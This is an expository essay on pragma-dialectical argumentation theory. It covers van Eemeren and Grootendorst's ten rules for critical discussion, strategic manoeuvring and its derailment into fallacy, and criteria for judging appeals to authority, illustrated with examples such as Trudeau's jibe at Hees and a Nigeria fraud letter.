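# Derailment in argumentation and the line between reasonable and manipulative persuasion

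## What makes a move in an argument reasonable?

Pragma-dialectics is a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam in the early 1980s. It covers discussions in which one party makes a claim, the other doubts it, and they try to resolve the disagreement by replying to each other. Each contribution is called a "move". Van Eemeren and Grootendorst considered a move reasonable if it helps the parties resolve their difference of opinion on the merits, and a fallacy if it hinders them. They wrote ten rules for telling the two apart. Logic textbooks had used validity to draw this line, and the theory grew out of the finding that validity fits the known cases badly.

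### The definition that Hamblin attacked

Students in the mid-twentieth century mostly met fallacies in a short chapter or appendix of a logic textbook. Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, compared the leading textbooks and found more or less the same list in each, with the same explanations and often the same examples. He suspected that the writers were copying one another. In *Fallacies*, Hamblin (1970) called this "the standard treatment" and saw a single definition behind it, that a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* splits the definition into three conditions: a fallacy must be an argument, be invalid, and look valid. Some of the best-known fallacies are either valid or not arguments at all, so they don't fit the definition.

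Circular reasoning is valid, so validity does not separate it from good reasoning. The philosopher John Biro gives this example: all members of the committee are old Etonians; Fortesque is a member of the committee; so Fortesque is an old Etonian. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But unless there is some independent way of knowing about the committee, nobody can be sure that all its members went to Eton without first finding out whether Fortesque did. A listener who doubts the conclusion therefore has the same reason to doubt the first premise. If a bylaw admits only old Etonians to the committee, the same argument is a good one, because the bylaw gives an independent reason to accept that premise.

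Many personal attacks fail an even more basic condition, since they are not arguments at all. In 1970 the Canadian prime minister, Trudeau, was asked in the House of Commons to consider sending an information-gathering team to Biafra, the breakaway region of Nigeria, in a government Jetstar. He objected that the plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. Hees, a member of parliament, replied that he had bought the plane for the government himself and knew it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered with a jibe about Hees, who was known for his drinking, saying that the plane would not have to stop at all if Hees went along and breathed into the tank.

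A textbook would classify that remark as *ad hominem*, the fallacy of attacking the person, but the standard definition applies only if the remark contains an argument. Douglas Walton, the fallacy theorist who reported the exchange, read Trudeau's insinuation as an argument that Hees's argument did not deserve to be taken seriously. Hitchcock replies in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that Hees had made a statement, not an argument, and that Trudeau was most likely not trying to show that the statement was false. The joke was a diversion that spared Trudeau from admitting that Hees was right. It has no premises or conclusion, so it cannot be tested for validity.

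The definition also counts too many arguments as fallacies. Someone who concludes from fifty years of records that a river will flood next spring may be reasoning well. But the argument is invalid, because the records could all be correct and the river could still not flood, so it counts as a fallacy if it looks valid to somebody. That last condition is also a problem, as van Eemeren points out in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse* (2007), because an argument may seem fine to one person and not to another who already knows what is wrong with it.

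Hamblin probably overstated how many people held the definition. Hansen's *The Straw Thing of Fallacy Theory* (2002) reviewed the textbooks and older logic books and found little support for the claim that it was dominant. Irving Copi, whose *Introduction to Logic* Hamblin criticized, had written of arguments that seem "correct", which is a looser word than "valid". This corrects the history, but it doesn't help the case for validity as the sole test of a fallacy, because the committee and fuel tank examples still count against it.

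Hamblin's own remedy was to widen logic to include dialogue. He devised formal dialogue games, with rules for what a speaker may say at each turn and a "commitment store", a running record of what each speaker has committed to. This let him treat begging the question as a breach of a game's rules, as teaching notes from McMaster University explain. John Woods and Walton instead kept the traditional list of fallacies and looked for a suitable logic for each one. Van Eemeren calls this approach ad hoc because the list is an accident of history and a separate theory for each item gives no common reason why any of them is a fallacy.

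### The critical discussion

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst applied the idea of rules for dialogue to ordinary talk and writing. They began with the simplest case, in which one person, the protagonist, puts forward a standpoint, a claim that he or she must defend if asked. The other person, the antagonist, doubts or criticises it. Suppose Anna claims that the town should close its high street to cars, and Ben is not convinced. Anna gives reasons, Ben questions them, and Anna answers or adds more, until she gives up the claim or he gives up his doubt. A critical discussion is the ideal form of this exchange, in which only the quality of the reasons decides who gives way. This ideal is based on what van Eemeren calls a critical rationalist view, which holds that all human thought is fallible and that we should therefore test whether a standpoint withstands criticism.

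Ben can doubt Anna's standpoint without holding one of his own. In that case, only Anna has something to defend, and the difference of opinion is "non-mixed". If he claims that the street should stay open, the difference is "mixed", and each of them is the protagonist of one standpoint.

A critical discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish which standpoint is in dispute and where each of them stands. In the opening stage, they agree on who has to defend what, which rules they will follow, and which facts and values they both accept. Anna and Ben might agree that the shops' takings matter and that last summer's trial closure is fair evidence. In the argumentation stage, Anna defends the standpoint from those starting points and Ben tests her defence. In the concluding stage, they determine whether they have resolved the difference, and in whose favour. Real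 arguers seldom proceed so neatly, and most leave the opening stage unspoken. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst meant the model as a standard for judging real exchanges.

### The ten rules

The discussion rules state each party's obligations to the other during these stages. They appear below in van Eemeren's order, reworded in plain language, each with one typical breach.

| Rule | What it requires | A typical breach | Stage |
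|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither party may prevent the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one. | Declaring a standpoint taboo | Confrontation |
| 2. Burden of proof | Whoever puts forward a standpoint must defend it when the other party asks. | Telling the doubter to prove the standpoint wrong | Opening |
| 3. Standpoint | An attack must concern the standpoint that the other party really put forward. | Exaggerating the other party's view to make it easier to attack (the straw man) | Any |
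| 4. Relevance | A party may defend a standpoint only with argumentation that relates to it. | Playing on the audience's feelings in place of giving reasons | Argumentation |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Neither party may disown a premise that he or she left implicit, or foist one on the other. | Denying an assumption on which one's own argument depends | Argumentation |
| 6. Starting point | Neither party may pass off a premise as common ground, or deny one that is common ground. | Using a premise that amounts to the standpoint itself (circular reasoning) | Argumentation |
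| 7. Argument scheme | A defence is conclusive only if it uses an appropriate argument scheme and applies it correctly. | Generalising from too few cases | Argumentation |
| 8. Validity | The reasoning must be valid, or become valid once someone fills in the unstated premises. | "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" | Argumentation |
| 9. Closure | After a failed defence the protagonist retracts the standpoint; after a successful one the antagonist retracts the doubt. | Concluding that a standpoint is true because nobody has successfully defended the opposite | Concluding |
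| 10. Usage | Both parties must speak clearly and interpret each other carefully and accurately. | Exploiting a word with two meanings | Any |

In this theory, a fallacy is a breach of any of these rules by either party at any stage. The argument about Fortesque can breach the starting point rule. An antagonist who doubts that Fortesque went to Eton can hardly have already granted that every member of the committee did, so a protagonist who treats that premise as common ground is claiming a concession that the antagonist never made. If the antagonist knows about the bylaw, he can grant the premise and still doubt the conclusion until he sees that it follows.

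Sorting fallacies by the rule they break also changes the traditional list. In *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) divide the misuse of authority, which textbooks treat as one fallacy, into three. A speaker who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" breaks the burden-of-proof rule by offering a personal guarantee instead of a defence. A speaker whose defence consists of parading his own qualities breaks the relevance rule. A speaker who cites someone with no expertise in the field uses the argument scheme incorrectly. The theory also covers obstructions that previously had no name, such as denying one's own unexpressed premise.

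Only one of the ten rules concerns logical validity, and it now covers fewer arguments than it once did. In van Eemeren and Garssen's wording, the validity rule has moved up to seventh place, ahead of the argument scheme rule, and applies only to reasoning that an arguer states explicitly and in full. The argument scheme rule now covers reasoning that leaves something unsaid, which includes most everyday arguments.

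An argument scheme is the pattern by which a reason supports a standpoint. The pragma-dialectical classification has three main types. In symptomatic argumentation, one thing is a sign of another, as in van Eemeren's example that Paul must love cheese because he is Dutch. Causal argumentation goes from a cause to its effect or from an effect to its cause, and argumentation by analogy goes from one case to a similar one. The appeal to authority is a symptomatic argument, as when someone takes Chomsky's statement that the competence for learning a language is innate as a sign that it is innate.

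Each scheme comes with critical questions for checking whether an arguer has applied it correctly. For the appeal to expert opinion, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two from Walton's work: whether the person is really an expert in the subject, and whether they made the claim in a professional capacity rather than, say, while drunk at a party. Two affirmative answers create a presumption in favour of the claim, which later information may still overturn, and one negative answer cancels it. In pragma-dialectics, an appeal to authority breaks the argument scheme rule if it leaves a critical question without a satisfactory answer. Answering the questions requires knowledge of the expert and the field, which the form of the argument doesn't provide.

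### Why these ten?

Van Eemeren and his colleagues defend the rules on two grounds. They call the first problem validity (in later work, problem-solving validity), meaning that each rule removes an obstacle that would keep the parties from resolving their difference. We can check this by imagining that a rule is missing. Without the freedom rule, Ben might never voice his doubt, and a difference that stays hidden cannot be resolved. If Anna could decline to defend her claim, he would have nothing to test. If he could attack a claim she never made, he might win without addressing the one she did make. A protagonist who is allowed to invent common ground can prove anything, and parties who use words loosely may end up with a pseudo-solution, agreeing on a sentence that each understands differently.

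This argument justifies the ten rules as means to an end, and as such it is fairly persuasive. It gives a reason for each rule, whereas the old list of fallacies gave none. It is harder to establish that the ten rules are enough. Van Eemeren and Garssen say that together the rules provide "in principle" all the standards needed to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits, but they concede that their catalogue of violations is incomplete. The argument also assumes that resolving a difference of opinion is the right end. Critics dispute this, arguing that two people can follow every rule and still agree on something they have no good reason to believe.

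The second ground is conventional validity, which means that the people who have to argue under the rules accept them. Even a well-designed procedure can be useless to two parties who do not accept it, because neither will feel bound by the outcome. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels tested whether people accept the rules in experiments from 1996 to 2008, in which ordinary respondents mostly rated rule-breaking contributions as unreasonable. Van Eemeren and Garssen place this ground second because there is no point in asking whether people accept a rule before showing that it works. That seems right, since people can accept a bad procedure.

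### Trudeau and Hees again

Hees, who was in a position to know, cast doubt on Trudeau's standpoint about the plane. Under the rules of a critical discussion, Trudeau would then have had to defend the standpoint or retract it, and he avoided both by joking about the fuel tank. Van Eemeren classes the joke as a breach of the freedom rule because it left Hees hardly able to maintain his opposition. The prime minister had just called him a drunk, which would have undermined anything he went on to say about refuelling stops.

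The classification involves some judgement, since nobody physically stopped Hees from speaking again and ridicule has to count as pressure strong enough to prevent doubt. The burden-of-proof rule could also apply, because van Eemeren describes the remark as a way of evading the defence of a standpoint. Still, the freedom rule captures how Trudeau managed the evasion, which helps with a puzzle that Aikin (2025) raises about the usual analysis in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*. If a personal attack is obviously irrelevant to the truth of what the other person said, how could it ever work? Here it could work simply because Hees would look foolish if he went on, even if nobody in the House drew a false conclusion about the range of a Jetstar.

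Hitchcock agrees that Trudeau was dodging but denies that the remark was a fallacy, because he reserves that word for mistakes in reasoning and thinks Trudeau made none. He does allow a possible exception for personal attacks in a dialogue whose rules require a party to respond in substance to the other's position. A critical discussion is such a dialogue. The remaining disagreement between Hitchcock and van Eemeren is over whether the rules of a critical discussion should apply to an exchange in the House of Commons, and analyzing the logic of Trudeau's remark cannot settle that.

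## What is strategic manoeuvring, and when does it derail?

The ten rules give a reason for calling Trudeau's joke a fallacy, but they don't explain why it worked. From the late 1990s, van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser, a colleague at Amsterdam, treated this as a general gap in the theory. *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2003) lists three things that pragma-dialectics and similar theories had failed to provide: adequate criteria for deciding in a concrete case whether someone had broken a rule, an explanation of why so many fallacies persuade people, and an explanation of why listeners so easily miss them.

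The old textbook definition of a fallacy as an argument that *seems* valid had at least hinted at deception. Hamblin objected that "seems" made the definition subjective. Most theorists agreed and, in van Eemeren's account, stopped asking how fallacies work, although the Latin *fallax* means deceitful. According to van Eemeren and Houtlosser, the theorists who studied dialogue looked only at the critical purposes behind its rules and ignored what else arguers might want, such as winning.

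The gap would matter less if fallacies seldom persuaded anyone. Van Eemeren acknowledges that Daniel O'Keefe's reviews of persuasion experiments seem to suggest this, since sound arguments generally persuaded better than fallacious ones. But that finding is about averages, and many fallacies could still persuade.

### Arguing reasonably and arguing to win

Rhetoric is the study of what persuades an audience, and dialectic is the study of how people test claims through argument and criticism. Scholars have mostly kept the two apart since the seventeenth century, and many consider them incompatible. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser thought that ordinary arguers try to persuade and to test claims at the same time. Anna, who wants the town to close its high street to cars, would like to settle the question properly and also to persuade Ben. In *Maniobras estratégicas*, van Eemeren (2012) grants that,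 from one point of view, arguers care even more about getting the result they want.

In *Strategic Maneuvering*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006) use "strategic manoeuvring" to mean arguers' efforts to reconcile being effective with keeping to the standards of reasonable discussion. The term is not an accusation, since anyone who picks a good example or clear wording is manoeuvring strategically.

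Every such move has three aspects: the choice of topic, the adaptation to the audience and the presentation. Suppose Anna addresses a meeting of shopkeepers, with Ben among them:

"You know better than I do what a bad Saturday costs. Last summer we had ten Saturdays without cars, and takings rose on eight of them."

Anna could have talked about noise, clean air or children's safety, but she chose takings. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call the range of options open to her the "topical potential". She adapts to her audience by starting from the shopkeepers' own experience and judging the trial by what they care about. She presents her case in short sentences, repeats a figure, and mentions the eight good Saturdays but leaves her listeners to work out the other two. She has broken no rule if the figures are correct and she is willing to answer Ben when he asks about the weather or the weekday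 trade.

The three aspects always occur together, but one is often more conspicuous than the others, and Van Eemeren and Houtlosser suggest naming the manoeuvre after it. An emphatic appeal to an authority is mainly a choice of topic, adopting the other party's arguments is mainly an adaptation to the audience, and repeating the standpoint is mainly a matter of presentation. They speak of a full "argumentative strategy" only when a party's choices in all three respects consistently work in the same direction.

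They identify the purpose of a manoeuvre by considering what result the speaker could achieve at that point, which reasonable moves were available, what the setting allows, and what the parties have already committed themselves to. Anna chose takings over clean air because Ben had already agreed that takings matter and that the trial was fair evidence, whereas she would first have had to persuade him that clean air was relevant.

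A party's aims change across the four stages of a critical discussion. Van Eemeren pairs each stage's dialectical aim with a rhetorical analogue, the version of that aim that best suits the party.

| Stage | Dialectical aim | Rhetorical analogue | What Anna might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Make clear what the issues are and where each party stands | Define the difference around the issues one wants to discuss | Present the dispute as one about trade, where Ben would sooner discuss parking |
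| Opening | Agree on the procedure and on the facts and values to argue from | Obtain a convenient burden of proof and helpful concessions | Ask Ben to accept the trial as fair evidence |
| Argumentation | Test whether the standpoint holds up, given those starting points | Build the most convincing case, or the most effective attack | Lead with the takings |
| Concluding | Determine whether the difference is resolved, and in whose favour | Secure the conclusion that one may keep one's standpoint, or one's doubt | List the objections that she has answered and ask Ben whether any remain |

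### The definition of derailment

A party can pursue any of the rhetorical aims in the table too far. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that strategic manoeuvring has derailed when a party lets its aim of persuading the opponent overrule its commitment to a critical exchange, so that its moves are "no longer in agreement with the critical norms". They add that a derailment always breaks a rule for critical discussion, and that fallacies are violations that arise this way.

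Suppose Ben is still doubtful at the next meeting, and Anna says, "We all agreed that the trial was a success, so why are we still discussing it?" Ben had agreed only that the trial was fair evidence. Anna breaks the starting point rule by claiming a concession he never made. If she does it because she is tired of his doubts and wants to win, her move fits the definition.

The definition combines a motive with a result, but either can occur without the other. Suppose Anna wants to win so badly that she would invent figures, but finds that the real ones are good enough. If she reports them correctly and answers Ben's questions, she has broken no rule, so the motive isn't sufficient for derailment.

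It is harder to say whether the motive is necessary. Anna might honestly misremember what Ben said. Read literally, the definition does not cover her mistake, because no wish to win has overruled anything. But van Eemeren also holds that any breach of the rules is a fallacy, whoever commits it, and that fallacies are derailments. On that view, Anna's mistake is a derailment. The definition and this view conflict if "overruled" refers to something that must happen in the speaker's mind.

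One of van Eemeren's examples shows how little he relies on the speaker's state of mind when judging a case. A radio interviewer asked Femke Halsema, then leader of the Dutch Green Left party, whether any of its Turkish members would have problems with recognising the Armenian genocide. She replied that the party had no such members, because that would be bad for the party. The fallacy is concluding that something is false because it would be unwelcome. The diagnosis is the same whether Halsema was dodging the question, joking or thinking wishfully.

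Later statements of the theory also favour defining derailment as a breach of the rules. Van Eemeren and Garssen write that strategic manoeuvring derails when it violates any of the rules, and they don't mention an overruled commitment. Van Eemeren explains that the theory "externalises" commitments by treating them as obligations that people take on by what they say and can be held to afterwards, separate from what they privately believe or intend. *The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* (2010) describes strategic manoeuvring as "basically an analytic concept", a tool for reconstructing what people do when they argue.

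The breach is therefore essential to derailment, and the motive is best understood as explaining why breaches happen. That explanation is useful because it leads analysts to look at the points in a discussion where winning conflicts with being reasonable. But the motive is a hypothesis about the speaker, and an analyst can establish that Anna misreported Ben's concession without knowing why she did.

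A drawback of this reading is that "derailment" and "fallacy" pick out the same moves. The newer term still relates each fallacy to the sound move it resembles, but it doesn't accuse the speaker of anything more. Anna derails the discussion whether she lies about what Ben conceded or misremembers it. That makes sense if the question is whether the discussion can still resolve the difference on its merits, since both obstruct this equally. But we can't use this classification to decide how much to blame Anna or whether she manipulated Ben, which may also depend on whether she was hiding her influence on him.

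### Speakers with no commitment to overrule

Some speakers never intend to argue reasonably. Van Eemeren discusses a fraudulent e-mail, one of the so-called Nigeria letters, that the linguist Manfred Kienpointner had analysed. The sender claims to be Michael Chris, a barrister who advised an American couple named Brown until they died in a plane crash in 2002. He says Mr Brown had asked him to sell the estate, worth 13.8 million dollars, and give the money to a ministry. He confesses that he first meant to embezzle it, but says he has since become a born-again Christian and needs a good Christian to help him. He adds that God revealed the recipient's name to him after fervent prayer. People who answered such letters sent their own money to get the fortune released.

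Mr Chris, the sender, presumably had no commitment to a critical exchange, but his appeal to God's authority can still derail. If derailment required a real commitment that the wish to persuade overrules, the least scrupulous arguers would be the only ones incapable of it. The relevant commitments are instead externalised, meaning that people take them on through what they say. Van Eemeren and Garssen note that people who give reasons are taken to indicate that they respect the principle of reasonableness. By giving reasons, Mr Chris takes on the obligations of someone who argues, whatever he privately intends.

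The same reasoning applies to a computer program that produces arguments. Anyone can check whether its text misstates what the user said, or relies on an expert in the wrong field, without knowing whether the program intends or wants anything. The program may not be like a speaker whose wish to win overrides his scruples. If something has pushed it towards persuading people at the expense of the rules, its instructions and training are the places to look for the cause.

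Externalised commitments presuppose somebody who can be held to them, and it is unclear who that is when a program produces the text. When Anna misreports a concession, Ben can insist that she withdraw the claim. A program may withdraw a claim in one conversation and repeat it in the next, so the obligation may have to fall on the people who deploy it. We can judge whether the text breaks a rule without settling who is responsible for it.

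### Breaking a rule and winning

A derailed move may persuade or fail to persuade, and so may a sound one.

| | It persuades | It does not persuade |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker keeps to the rules** | Anna reports the takings, Ben checks them and he drops his doubt. | Anna reads out the same figures with every possible reservation, and Ben loses the thread. |
| **The speaker breaks a rule** | A reader believes that God chose him to help Mr Chris, and sends money. | Another reader of the same letter laughs and deletes it. |

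The letter makes the same appeal to divine revelation to both readers. The appeal misuses authority in both cases, so it is fallacious whether or not it persuades the reader. Anna's dull presentation also lacks balance, but in the opposite way. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser note that arguers may neglect their persuasive interests for fear of appearing unreasonable. They use the word "derailed" only when arguers put persuasion ahead of the rules, because this may victimise the other party.

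Even when a letter brings in money, it is hard to tell how much the fallacy contributed. Letters of this kind appeal mainly to greed, and van Eemeren says that such an appeal is not automatically a fallacy. A reader might have ignored the religious story and thought only of the 13.8 million dollars. To find out whether a derailed move persuades people, a researcher would have to compare it with a sound but otherwise identical version.

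What counts as success also matters, because an arguer can gain by silencing an opponent without persuading anybody, as Trudeau did with his joke about Hees.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser expect that moves a critical audience finds rhetorically strong will almost certainly follow the rules. This is plausible, but largely because we would hardly call an audience critical if breaches of the rules easily impressed it. If the audience is tired, credulous or poorly informed about the subject, a move's effectiveness is much weaker evidence that it is reasonable.

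### Why listeners miss a derailment

Van Eemeren and his colleagues say that fallacies persuade largely because people fail to notice them. Anna's remark that "we all agreed that the trial was a success" illustrates three of the reasons they give.

Anna's remark has a sound counterpart, a legitimate move of the same type. She could reasonably use almost the same words to remind Ben of something he really had conceded. Van Eemeren compares a fallacy and its sound counterpart to two animals of the same species, which are harder to tell apart than a cat and a dog. A newcomer to the meeting would need to know what Ben had said earlier to tell which move Anna had made.

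Listeners also presume that speakers are being reasonable. Van Eemeren takes this point from the communication scholar Sally Jackson, who argued in 1995 that people normally expect each other to keep to the rules of discussion and extend that expectation to every move, including fallacious ones. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser add that the presumption holds unless there are clear signs otherwise. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, merely offering reasons can strengthen it, because some people take this as a sign that the speaker has thought the matter through. Presuming reasonableness is sensible, since a conversation in which everyone checked everything would make no progress. But it means that Ben, hearing Anna's confident "we all agreed", may begin to doubt his own memory.

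Speakers do not want to look unreasonable, if only because it would make them less persuasive. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser therefore expect them to stick to the accepted means of arguing and "stretch" these until they also serve the purpose of persuading. Anna enlarges a concession that Ben did make, rather than shouting him down or forbidding him to speak. This is harder for him to reject than an outright invention, because he has to admit that he agreed to something and then explain how it differs from what she claims.

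Resemblance and presumption can conceal an honest mistake as well as a calculated move. Stretching, however, involves motive, because it depends on the speaker wanting to keep up an appearance of reasonableness. All three are plausible explanations of how a fallacy might escape notice, but they don't establish how often one does. Experiments that compare plain fallacies with disguised ones can test this more directly.

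Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that fallacious manoeuvring *seems* to comply with the rules but does not, which brings back the word Hamblin had objected to. In the old definition, an argument had to seem valid to count as a fallacy, whereas in this account a breach of the rules counts even if it is so crude that it fools nobody. How a move seems to a particular listener helps explain why it succeeds with that listener, but does not affect whether it broke a rule.

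### How a continuum can have a boundary

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that each type of manoeuvring has its own continuum from clearly sound moves to clearly fallacious ones, and that the boundary between them is not always clear, even though a breach of a rule sounds like a yes-or-no matter.

Suppose Anna argues that closing streets to cars is good for shops in general. If her evidence is one street on one sunny Saturday, she has generalised from too few cases and broken the argument scheme rule. Evidence from two hundred comparable streets over several years would be enough. No exact number of streets separates the fallacy from the sound argument, but one street on one sunny Saturday is not enough. Day and night also differ, although nobody can name the second at which one becomes the other. We can understand in this way van Eemeren's statement that a fallacious move crosses an "essential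 boundary", whether that boundary is absolute or gradual.

The boundary between sound and fallacious moves is sometimes clear. Van Eemeren gives the example of two people who agree before a game of Scrabble that a particular dictionary will decide which words are English. A player who then defends a word by pointing to its entry has clearly made a sound appeal to authority. Van Eemeren and Garssen regard misquoting an authority as fallacious in every context. In other cases, the boundary depends on the setting. Citing a precedent may be a legitimate appeal to authority in a court of law but not in a scientific discussion. The general rule stays the same, but the soundness conditions that a move has to meet vary with the setting. Van Eemeren and Garssen count this variation as another reason why fallacies escape notice, since people who know a move as sound in one setting can easily overlook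 that it is fallacious in another.

More information can settle some doubtful cases. If we don't know whether Ben conceded that the trial was a success, we could check the minutes of the meeting. But van Eemeren and Garssen also recognise moves that remain in between even when everyone fully understands them, because they resemble neither of the extremes that textbooks use as examples. They give such moves as another reason why people have trouble telling sound arguments from fallacious ones. Van Eemeren insists on separate names for the two sides of the boundary, so that a "personal attack" may be sound but an *argumentum ad hominem* never is. These names help with clear cases, but an analyst who has to pick one for an in-between move will be claiming more precision than the rules support.

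Anna's ten Saturdays are probably a case of this kind if she uses them to predict what a permanent closure would do. They give her some evidence, but not much, because they all fell in one summer in one town. Ben can reasonably ask for a longer trial before he gives up his doubt, but he would go too far if he called her argument a fallacy.

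## How is a derailed move told from its sound counterpart?

To tell whether Anna's "We all agreed that the trial was a success" is a fair reminder or a derailment, an analyst needs to know both the ten rules and what counts as common ground in a meeting like this one. Pragma-dialectics therefore distinguishes norms, which are the rules, from criteria, which are the tests of whether somebody has kept to them.

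### Norms and criteria

*Reasonableness in Context* (2014), a conference paper on how institutions affect the evaluation of arguments, separates norms from criteria by their form. A norm lays down what people should or should not do, whereas a criterion only defines what counts as what. For example, it is a norm that protagonists must retract a standpoint that the antagonist has conclusively attacked. Applying this norm requires a definition of a conclusive attack. Under the theory's fifteen-rule procedure, from which van Eemeren and Grootendorst derived the familiar ten rules, an attack is conclusive if it succeeds against either the content of the argumentation or its force as a justification. This definition is a criterion because it doesn't oblige anybody to do anything.

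Some criteria for judging a move apply in every setting, such as the requirement to quote an authority correctly. Others apply only in a particular activity type, a conventional setting for argument such as a trial, a negotiation or a chat. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser give the example of a lawyer who completes an argument by citing a law code. In a public debate, citing the code may not be enough, for instance because people are debating whether to change the law.

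Anyone who calls a move a fallacy has to give both the rule it breaks and the criterion for deciding that the rule was broken. An analyst who says "Anna broke the starting point rule" must add that a proposition counts as common ground only if both parties have accepted it, and that Ben never accepted the one Anna relied on.

The main alternative is to let the norms vary with the type of dialogue. Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe hold that each type has its own goals and rules, and that a good argument is one that contributes to the goal of the dialogue in which it occurs. Walton calls threats typical of negotiation but highly fallacious in a dialogue meant to persuade. In *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007) agree that a verdict always depends on context, but they object that "typical" describes what negotiators do and doesn't show that it is reasonable.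 They add that a speaker caught in a fallacy could try to escape the charge by claiming to have been proposing a different type of dialogue, one in which the move is acceptable.

A single set of norms closes that loophole because it still applies however the dialogue changes. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call the norms general and only speculate that they may be universal.

### From the words to a verdict

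Suppose an analyst has to judge Anna's whole remark: "We all agreed that the trial was a success, so why are we still discussing it?" The analyst first reconstructs the exchange, keeping only what bears on the difference of opinion. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser allow four kinds of change: adding what the speaker left implicit, rewording what is unclear, reordering, and deleting what plays no part. Anna's question is rhetorical, so the analyst rewrites it as a claim that there is nothing left to discuss. The analyst also adds the premise Anna left unsaid, that the town should make a successful trial permanent.

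The analyst then assigns the move to a stage by its function, not by when it occurs. Anna speaks late in the evening and sounds as if she is closing the discussion, but her remark belongs to the argumentation stage because she uses the supposed agreement as a premise. Another analyst might reasonably treat the remark as an attempt to end the discussion early and check it against the closure rule as well.

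The next step is to identify the type of manoeuvre, here an appeal to a concession, and its sound counterpart, an accurate reminder. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *Fallacies As Derailments Of Strategic Maneuvering*, recommend starting from types of manoeuvre because most names on the traditional list of fallacies describe only the error. An analyst who starts from "begging the question" and looks for its typical features has no independent account of a good move of the same kind.

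Four parameters then help to establish what the move is for and what it has to comply with.

| Parameter | What the analyst considers | Anna's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Results sought | What the speaker could achieve with this move at this point | Ben drops his doubt, or has to justify it in front of the shopkeepers |
| Routes available | Which reasonable moves could lead there | Repeating the figures, asking Ben what still worries him, or quoting his concession as he made it |
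| Institutional constraints | What the conventions of the activity type require or allow | A public meeting with minutes but no formal rules of evidence |
| Mutual commitments | What each party has already accepted | Ben has accepted that takings matter and that the trial is fair evidence |

Finally, the analyst checks the soundness conditions, which this type of move must meet in this context to stay within the rules. For an appeal to a concession, they would include that the other party accepted that exact proposition and did so for the purposes of this discussion. Anna's remark fails because Ben accepted a weaker proposition.

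The results and routes help explain why Anna might have made the remark, but whether it was sound depends on the setting and on Ben's commitments. If Ben had said "Fine, it was a success", the same remark, made with the same aim, would have been sound.

The setting can also change how much a commitment counts. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare three activity types. In adjudication, a judge ends the dispute after hearing both sides, and special rules cover the burden of proof, the facts that count as common ground and the acceptable kinds of proof. In mediation, a neutral third party helps the disputants reach an arrangement but cannot impose one. Negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and usually aims at a compromise.

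If Ben says in a negotiation that he could accept closed Saturdays in return for free parking, he has only told Anna what he would settle for. She would misuse the offer if she later cited it as an admission that closed Saturdays are good for trade. In a Dutch criminal trial, by contrast, the parties can use what the accused admitted under interrogation as a premise, whether it helps or harms him.

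### Appeals to authority

Suppose Anna says that closing the street will raise takings because Dr Meijer, an economist, says so. To judge whether she has kept to the argument scheme rule, an analyst asks the critical questions for this scheme. Van Eemeren and Garssen list several ways in which an appeal to authority can go wrong, and van Eemeren adds a condition about the occasion on which the authority spoke. Together they give these questions:

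- Does Dr Meijer's expertise cover the effect of street closures on trade?
- Does she really have the expertise that Anna ascribes to her?
- Has Anna quoted her correctly?
- Is this a point on which her expertise is relevant? An economist may know what will happen to takings, but that doesn't make her an authority on whether the town should value quiet above trade.
- Did she say it on an occasion when people had reason to take her seriously?

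In an informal conversation, the participants can decide for themselves when an appeal to authority is acceptable. Van Eemeren distinguishes three situations, which the Scrabble game from the previous section illustrates. If the players agreed beforehand that the *Concise Oxford Dictionary* would decide, a player may cite it but not *Webster's*, because the agreement has to cover the particular authority. If they agreed instead to accept only words that everyone playing knows, citing any dictionary is irrelevant and fallacious.

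The appeal can also become sound if the players reach an agreement later, after somebody has objected to the dictionary. If they haven't agreed, a player who cites a dictionary breaks no rule, but the others may start a new discussion about whether to accept it.

If they decide against the dictionary, *Fallacies As Derailments Of Strategic Maneuvering* classes the original appeal as fallacious "in retrospect". That seems harsh on a player who broke no rule at the time. It would be more natural to say that the appeal has failed, and that it becomes a fallacy only if the player keeps relying on it.

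Agreement can't be the whole test either. A Scrabble player who misreports the entry in the agreed dictionary still commits a fallacy. Agreement also doesn't always create authority. The players' agreement makes the dictionary an authority on which words count, but if Anna and Ben are arguing about street closures and agree to trust an astrologer about takings, the astrologer still knows nothing more about retail. Van Eemeren's conditions about agreement would allow that appeal, while the critical question about expertise would count against it.

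### The same appeal in a court and in a scientific dispute

Van Eemeren's own example of an appeal whose soundness varies with the setting is the appeal to precedent. Precedents usually concern points of law, which scientists don't debate, so a question of fact gives a cleaner comparison.

Suppose a warehouse burned down and a criminal court found that the fire was deliberate. Two people later say, "The fire was deliberate, because a criminal court found that it was." One is an insurer's lawyer in a civil suit over the claim, where the court treats an earlier criminal finding as proof unless the other side brings evidence against it. The other is a fire researcher disputing a colleague in a journal. The colleague thinks an electrical fault could have left the same burn marks.

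| Step | Civil court | Scientific dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint and reason | The fire was deliberate; a criminal court found that it was | The same |
| Stage and type | Argumentation stage; appeal to authority | The same |
| Results sought | The judge rejects the insurance claim | The colleague gives up the electrical explanation |
| Routes available | The earlier finding, expert witnesses, other evidence | Burn tests, measurements, comparison with other fires |
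| Institutional constraints | An earlier finding counts as proof until the other side rebuts it | Evidence counts if other researchers can examine it |
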